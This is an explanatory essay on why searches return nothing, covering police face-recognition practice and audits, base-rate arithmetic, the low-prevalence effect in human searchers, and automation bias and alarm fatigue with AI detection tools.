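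*An Analysis of User Errors in Searching an Online Catalog* (Dickson, 1984) found that about 37% of title searches and 23% of author searches at Northwestern University returned nothing. Some readers typed an author's first name before the surname, or began a title with "the", and the catalogue of the time couldn't handle either. These readers knew which work they wanted, and the library may well have had it.

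Face searches fail for similar reasons. Police may never have arrested the person, just as a library may not own a book, or the picture may be blurred, which is a bit like a misspelt name. The proportions won't be the same, since a modern police database has little in common with a library catalogue from the 1980s. But the logs show that ordinary mistakes and honest requests for things that aren't there can cause a large share of empty results.

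Someone can correct the spelling in a failed catalogue search and run it again to see whether the library had the book. This is better than counting spelling mistakes, because a misspelt search for a book the library doesn't own would have failed anyway. A police auditor could likewise rerun a failed search with a better picture of the suspect, but only if the force had kept the original picture or recorded where to find it. Police Scotland doesn't keep the picture after an empty result.

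### What detectives do next

On April 28, 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and the picture was badly pixelated, so the police department's face search returned no useful matches. A detective in the Facial Identification Section, the unit that runs these searches, thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. The detectives found good pictures of Harrelson on Google and ran the search with those instead. They picked someone from the results who they thought was the man in the pharmacy, and police eventually arrested that person for petty theft.

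Clare Garvie documented the case in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report for the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school. According to the center, analysts substituted photographs of celebrities "on multiple occasions" after poor photographs failed to produce good leads. Detectives also searched for a man wanted for assault using a picture of a New York Knicks basketball player.

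In the second search, the software looked for people who resembled Harrelson and had no information about the thief. The detectives still compared the candidates with the original picture, but that check was weaker than usual. Everyone near the top of the list resembled an actor who resembled the thief, so at least one of them was likely to look like a match, especially next to a picture with so little detail.

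Police have also edited pictures so that the software could use them. New York detectives pasted in open eyes from other people's photographs, and in one case replaced a suspect's open mouth with the lips of a model found on Google. Elsewhere, police searched with artists' sketches. Klum, Han and colleagues tested this in *Sketch Based Face Recognition* (2013), using commercial software and 10,000 photographs. The right person was among the top 200 candidates for only 4.1% to 6.7% of the sketches, compared with 2% if the 200 photographs had been picked at random.

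A search that rarely finds the right person can still return wrong matches. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the suspect is in the database. With clear photographs and the laboratory's error rates at a threshold of 0.80, about 80% of hits would be right. If the detective instead searches with a photograph of a lookalike, and it finds the suspect only 5% of the time when he is in the database but returns wrong faces as often as before, about 16% of hits would be right, though the detective would see the same kind of list.

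The NYPD now has stricter rules. Its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), requires a picture of the unidentified person and allows only small adjustments, such as cropping, rotating or correcting the brightness. An auditor could check compliance quite easily by comparing the searched image with the original footage, if the department kept both.

### Why repeated searches are risky

Every extra search for someone who isn't in the database is another chance to find a stranger. In the laboratory's test at 0.80, the software returned a wrong face in 2.7% of such searches. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one wrong face is

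1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰ ≈ 24%

With 25 tries, the chance of at least one false lead would be about 50%. A detective who keeps searching until something turns up will often end with a false lead, even though each search seemed fairly safe on its own.

In practice, repeated tries usually aren't independent. Submitting the same picture ten times should produce the same result each time, and ten stills of one man share his features. If he looks like nobody in the database, all ten may correctly return no match. Photographs of ten different lookalikes are closer to ten independent tries, so they are especially likely to produce false leads.

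Repeating a search also widens the gap between groups. At the laboratory's error rates, ten independent tries would have a 0.4% chance of returning at least one wrong face for white people and about a 65% chance for Black women.

Trying again is often sensible, though. If the first still shows a man looking down and the next shows his whole face, a good detective will search with the second one. Under the NYPD's policy, investigators are told when a picture is too poor and invited to submit more. Another search makes sense if the new picture adds information about the person police are looking for, as a clearer still does but an actor's portrait doesn't.

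Repeated searches also make hit rates harder to interpret. If a detective searches ten times for someone who isn't in the database, and gets nothing until the tenth search returns the wrong person, the force can record a success rate of 10% per search or 100% per case.

A detective can also repeat a search elsewhere. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants in New York, described a case in which the Facial Identification Section reported "no match" and a detective uploaded a possible match hours later. Internal records showed the match came from a different police unit. In another case, the city's fire department ran an image from a police appeal through its own system, identified someone and obtained driving licence records for the police. The court recognised that the police were relying on the fire department to do what they couldn't do themselves.

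These are allegations from defence lawyers, although the second also drew on a court's findings. In both cases, the official unit's log would show an empty result, with no sign that the search had continued. Searching outside the department's own photographs isn't always improper, since the NYPD allows it in a specific case if senior officials approve. But an auditor who saw only one unit's records would underestimate how many times police had looked for the same person.

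### What the audits found

New York's Department of Investigation published a review of the police department's face searches on November 17, 2026. The reviewers found that police largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). In the Intelligence Division, which investigates political activity, about a third of searches lacked the supervisor's review that the policy requires.

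Skipping that review probably raises a unit's hit rate. Suppose analysts propose a match in 30 of 100 searches and a supervisor would reject 10 of those matches. The unit would record 20 matches with the review and 30 without it. So a careless unit can have fewer empty results than a careful one, the opposite of what you would expect from an outcome test.

The NYPD's rules also make its empty results difficult to interpret. An investigator gets the same "report of negative results" whether the software found nobody similar, the analyst rejected everyone on the list, or the supervisor didn't approve the analyst's candidate. The rules require a second opinion from colleagues on possible matches, but not when the analyst finds nobody. This protects innocent people from false matches, which is the more urgent problem, but nobody routinely checks for missed matches.

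The department may have little idea how accurate its searches are. Amnesty International, which campaigns for a ban on police face recognition, read more than 2,700 of the department's documents and reports that the department stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. If that is right, the department stopped collecting the figures it would have needed to tell whether its searches were improving.

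A false match can do serious harm when officers don't check it. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search, although he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. The Chief reports that Legal Aid has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. There may be others, since not everyone arrested in New York is a Legal Aid client.

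The British inspectorate HMICFRS found similar problems in 2026. Some investigators didn't know that a face match is intelligence rather than evidence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. According to Bot Mutiny, relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody pictures they should have deleted. Most statistics would count a hit on one of those pictures as a success, even though police had no right to search it.

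Officers don't always record their searches either, according to CaraComp's account of the same inspection. Missing records can distort the hit rate in either direction. If officers make 100 searches, get 10 leads and forget to log half of the searches that found nothing, the hit rate will appear to be 18% instead of 10%. If they log every search but don't report all the leads, as probably happened in Scotland, the hit rate will appear lower than it is.

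The data-protection regulator, the ICO, reached broadly similar conclusions through audits. Its *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of Essex Police, which had paused its live cameras over possible inaccuracy and bias, and of Leicestershire Police, where the auditors looked at searches of stored photographs. By August the regulator had audited five forces. It found that they complied with the law more often when using live cameras than when searching stored photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This could be because a camera van on a high street attracts protesters and journalists, while searches of stored photographs happen inside the station, out of public view.

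Local Government Lawyer reports that the regulator asked for improvements, including training, senior oversight and clear records of what personal information police use and where it comes from. These audits are good evidence that many forces keep poor records, but much weaker evidence that misuse explains most empty results. An auditor who finds no reason in a log can't tell whether the officer had no reason or had a good one and didn't write it down.

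### Searching before every case closes

Police may also get more empty results because they follow instructions. In 2025, HMICFRS told British forces to require officers to search any images against the national database before closing an investigation. It praised the forces that searched most, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

Suppose a force used to run 1,000 searches a year in its most promising cases, and 15% of the people it looked for were in the database. Under the new rule, it also searches 3,000 images from cases it is about to close, where only 5% of the people are in the database. At a sensitivity of 92%, the results would be:

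| | Promising cases | Cases about to close | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct leads | 138 | 138 | 276 |
| Searches with a correct lead | 13.8% | 4.6% | 6.9% |

The success rate halves while the number of leads doubles, even though nobody has misused anything and the software is no worse. Results for the promising cases are the same before and after the rule, but a reviewer who saw only the last column might think that officers had started searching carelessly.

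The advice seems reasonable for a burglary with a clear picture of the burglar, since a search takes little time and the alternative is to close the case. The rule also gives officers less discretion, so victims depend less on whether their detective likes the technology. Once officers have to search every usable image, a low success rate becomes weak evidence of how strong their suspicions are and better evidence of who is in the database and how good the pictures are.

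The main objection to the rule is the risk to people in the database. At the laboratory's 2.7% error rate, the 3,000 extra searches would return about 77 wrong faces, and a looser threshold would return far more. Each one could make an innocent person a suspect if the officer doesn't check properly, and the 2026 inspection found that some officers don't. Biometric Update reports that police introduced the technology for serious and violent crime but were using it to investigate mail theft and antisocial behaviour, and that Essex Police used it in 16 investigations where they decided there had been no crime. For minor offences, it would be sensible to require a strict threshold and a second reviewer before telling officers to search everything.

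British forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024 and 291,341 in the year to March 2026. The new advice may explain the increase, but so may better software or more cameras. The 74% hit rate for the later period doesn't show which, because it counts unchecked candidates as hits.

### What a useful log would contain

Four facts about each search would make it much easier to tell misuse from bad luck:

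| What the force records | Sound but unlucky searching | Signs of misuse or carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A case number and an offence that an auditor can check | No case, or a reason so vague that it fits any search |
| Image quality | The best available picture of the right person | A blurred picture when a better one was on file, or a picture of somebody else |
| Repeats | A few tries, each with a new or clearer picture | Many tries with lookalikes or heavily edited pictures, stopping at the first hit |
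| Later outcome | Most people whom police later identify weren't in the database | Many were in the database, and a better picture would have found them |

The later outcome is the most useful of these and the hardest to get. When a fingerprint or a witness eventually identifies a suspect, someone has to check whether his photograph was in the database on the day of the search. If it wasn't, the empty result was correct. If it was, rerunning the search with the best picture available at the time shows whether the software or the officer's choice of picture was at fault. The outcome doesn't show whether the officer had a proper reason to search, since an officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity may still get a correct match.

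Recording a reason for each search is easy, but an operator can make one up, so auditors should compare a sample of reasons with the case files. The NYPD already requires a case or complaint number with every request. Repeat searches are easy to count if the system links every search to a case, including searches by other units and outside agencies. The system should also record the threshold and the collection searched.

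A police force can do this without keeping every unknown person's face. The log could store the number of pixels between the eyes, the number of faces in the picture and a reference to the original evidence in the case file. Police could then delete the search copy on schedule, and an auditor could still see that an officer had uploaded a tiny face from a crowd even though the case file contained a clear portrait.

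Even with good records, some honest officers will look bad. If 5% of searches normally produce a lead, a detective who runs 50 of them has about an 8% chance of getting none. In a force with 200 such detectives, about 15 would get no leads through bad luck alone. A supervisor should read their case files before drawing conclusions. The supervisor should also read some files from the detectives with the highest hit rates, because skipping reviews and trying lookalikes can both produce more hits.

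## Experiments on people whose tools rarely find anything

Even honest, well-trained operators may get worse at their job when there is seldom anything to find. Search records can't show this, but psychologists can test it by giving people searches with known answers and varying how often a target appears.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage and report whether a target was there. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

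Software with a fixed threshold can detect the same share of targets however rare they are, but people can miss a larger share as targets become rarer. If a person goes from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, their report of finding nothing is about four times weaker as evidence that nothing is there.

Wolfe describes a similar experiment with luggage in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. They checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They were better at finding weapons in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

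In the most realistic test, described in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but they were spread out so that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

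The radiologists also knew the session was an experiment and that no patient depended on them. They did better than in the clinic, even though these differences might have been expected to make them less careful. Some other medical experiments found that rarity had no effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy.

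### Haste, a stricter standard or a slip of the finger

Wolfe and his colleagues first thought that people who keep finding nothing stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often see the target but have already pressed the "nothing" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, fruit and other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key.

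| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections counted, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so people noticed well over half of these mistakes themselves.

This is good evidence for slips of the finger in fast, repetitive work. The participants did 1,400 searches in about 80 minutes, with average response times under three seconds. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag, so an undo button might help them. But radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and as Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge, slips are unlikely to explain many of their misses.

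Haste doesn't explain all the misses either. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter on their sides. They missed more letters when letters were rare, even though they didn't give up any faster. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

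Another explanation is that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare. This works much like a higher threshold in software, and it should reduce false alarms as well as correct reports. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe it as the main cause in most earlier research. Psychologists separate a stricter standard from a poorer ability to tell targets apart by calculating

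d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If only the standard changes, d′ stays the same.

For the Boston radiologists, d′ was about 1.8 in the special session and 1.4 in the clinic. If they had only become stricter, their false-positive rate would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. So they may also have searched less thoroughly or lost concentration. But with only 50 healthy cases, chance could explain much of the difference.

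### When people start to see more than is there

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. Warning them about the change, or paying them to be consistent, didn't stop this.

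The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

If this carried over to face searches, an officer who seldom saw a true match would gradually accept weaker resemblances. Under the low-prevalence effect, the officer would instead reject more true matches. Which is more likely may depend on whether officers find out if they were right.

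In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who got no feedback began to count more shades as blue, while those who were told after every dot whether they were right began to count fewer. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they answer "blue" and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

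Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, people missed more of the Ts when Ts were rare. Without it, their misses didn't reliably increase, but they raised more false alarms.

The widening seems weaker in skilled work. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 people with relevant medical jobs to spot abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells became rarer, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal if they received feedback, though the professionals less so. Neither group changed reliably without feedback. The study also cites three experiments on matching faces without feedback. In two, people became more willing to report the rarer kind of pair, and in the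 third they didn't change.

These experiments gave people feedback on every answer or on none, but many real operators, such as stadium guards, get feedback only when they search someone. The only mistakes they see are unnecessary searches, so they will probably come to require more evidence before searching. A detective who never hears what happened to a lead doesn't see even those mistakes, and might come to require less evidence. Knowing that targets are rare can also make people require more evidence, as it may have done in the Boston clinic.

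### Trusting an AI's all-clear

An AI tool that is nearly always right when it finds nothing gives people a good reason to stop checking. The example scanner with a 2% base rate clears about 485 harmless bags for every bag it clears that has something banned in it. A guard could work for weeks without seeing a wrong all-clear, and might then miss an obvious knife in a cleared bag. Researchers call this over-trust automation bias.

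In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted the AI's output in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality and in about three-quarters of its false alarms. Yet their overall score for telling abnormal images from normal ones rose from 68.9% without the AI to 90.0% with it (guessing would score 50%). The harm from the AI's misses is also smaller than the 70% suggests, because readers would have missed some of those abnormalities without it.

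*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Not all of the wrong suggestions were false all-clears, and real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But ten right answers were apparently enough to make the radiologists trust the tool too much, and a tool that rarely finds anything can give thousands of them.

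Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%.

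People don't always trust machines more than colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

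People's over-trust in chatbots is a reason for chatbots to withhold answers they are unsure of. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, of which it got 76 wrong. People who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Seeing the answers helped a lot on the 46 questions the AI got right, so hiding every doubtful answer would also take away that help. But if a system passes questions to people because the AI is unsure, showing them its guess partly defeats the purpose.

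### False alarms and ignored warnings

Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem. After enough false alarms, people stop responding properly to true ones, the way neighbours ignore a car alarm that goes off every night.

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, the AI alone found 94.1% of strokes but also flagged half of the cases without one. Five readers coped with this well:

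| | Strokes found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| Readers alone | 74.6% | 11.2% |
| Readers with AI | 90.6% | 16.0% |

The readers rejected most of the false alarms. They found far more strokes with the AI than without it, but fewer than the AI found alone, so they must also have rejected a few correct alarms.

The study is a weak test of alarm fatigue, however, because about two-thirds of the cases were strokes, so four out of five alarms were right. If only 1% of patients had a stroke, about one in 54 of the same software's alarms would be right. After a month, a doctor might dismiss nearly all of them. The feedback experiments suggest that people would become stricter, but they didn't involve an AI's alarms.

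A direct test would give two groups of readers the same true alarms but different numbers of false ones over several weeks, then compare how many true alarms each group dismissed. The medical studies here didn't vary the number of false alarms in this way, so they show that people sometimes dismiss true alarms, but not that earlier false alarms were the cause.

### Fake threats in real bags

Airports have a remedy for rare targets called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get regular feedback. At many airports covered by EU rules, those who miss too many must take more training and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022),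 in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

In a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave people 250 searches, 10% of which contained a target, and added 50 extra targets among them. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, not just by providing feedback.

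But planting targets mostly helped people find real targets that resembled the planted ones, because people learned which shapes to look for. An airport that plants only handguns may do little to help screeners find an unusual bomb. This is a serious limitation because the rarest items are the easiest to miss. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

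The number of planted targets probably matters too. Becker's team raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. The planted cancers in Boston raised it only from about 0.3% to 1%, and radiologists still missed 30% of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, and 34% of the images looked wrong. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with only 8% of those with bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake threats, which could overstate how many real ones they would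 catch.

Threat image projection probably helps screeners find familiar threats, but the evidence that it helps them find real threats is indirect. It's still worth using, since it also shows managers which screeners are struggling.

### Testing the person and the tool together

Suppose a scanner finds 90% of banned items, and a guard looking at the same images without its help finds 70%. The sensitivity of the two together depends on how the guard responds:

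combined sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × g

Here s is the scanner's sensitivity, a is the share of its correct alerts that the guard acts on, and g is the share of its misses that the guard catches anyway. With 200 banned items, the results could be:

| What the guard does | Items found | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alert and still checks cleared bags | 194 | 97% |
| Acts on every alert but trusts every all-clear | 180 | 90% |
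| Ignores 1 in 5 correct alerts and trusts every all-clear | 144 | 72% |
| Works without the scanner | 140 | 70% |

(The first row assumes that the guard finds 70% of the items the scanner misses. The real share is probably lower, because an item that is hard for the scanner may also be hard for a person.)

A test of the software alone would give 90% whichever guard used it, which understates what a careful guard can do with it and greatly overstates its value to a guard who has stopped paying attention. Such a test might also lead a hospital to reject the stroke software for its 50% false-positive rate, although readers who used it found many more strokes with few extra false alarms. The MASAI trial avoided this problem by measuring what radiologists found when they used AI in ordinary screening.

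The test also needs a realistic base rate. The Boston radiologists found 88% of cancers in a special session where half of the mammograms showed one, but 70% in the clinic. A hospital that relied on the special session would therefore put its miss rate at 12% when it was actually 30%. Realistic tests are slow, since including 50 targets at a base rate of 1% takes 5,000 cases. Planting a few known cases a week in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids most of the extra reading.

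For an AI tool, some of the planted cases should be ones the software is known to miss. An airport could mix these with cases that the software flags correctly. The share of missed cases that screeners caught would show whether they still looked at bags the software had cleared, and the share of correct alerts they dismissed would show whether false alarms had made them less attentive to alerts.
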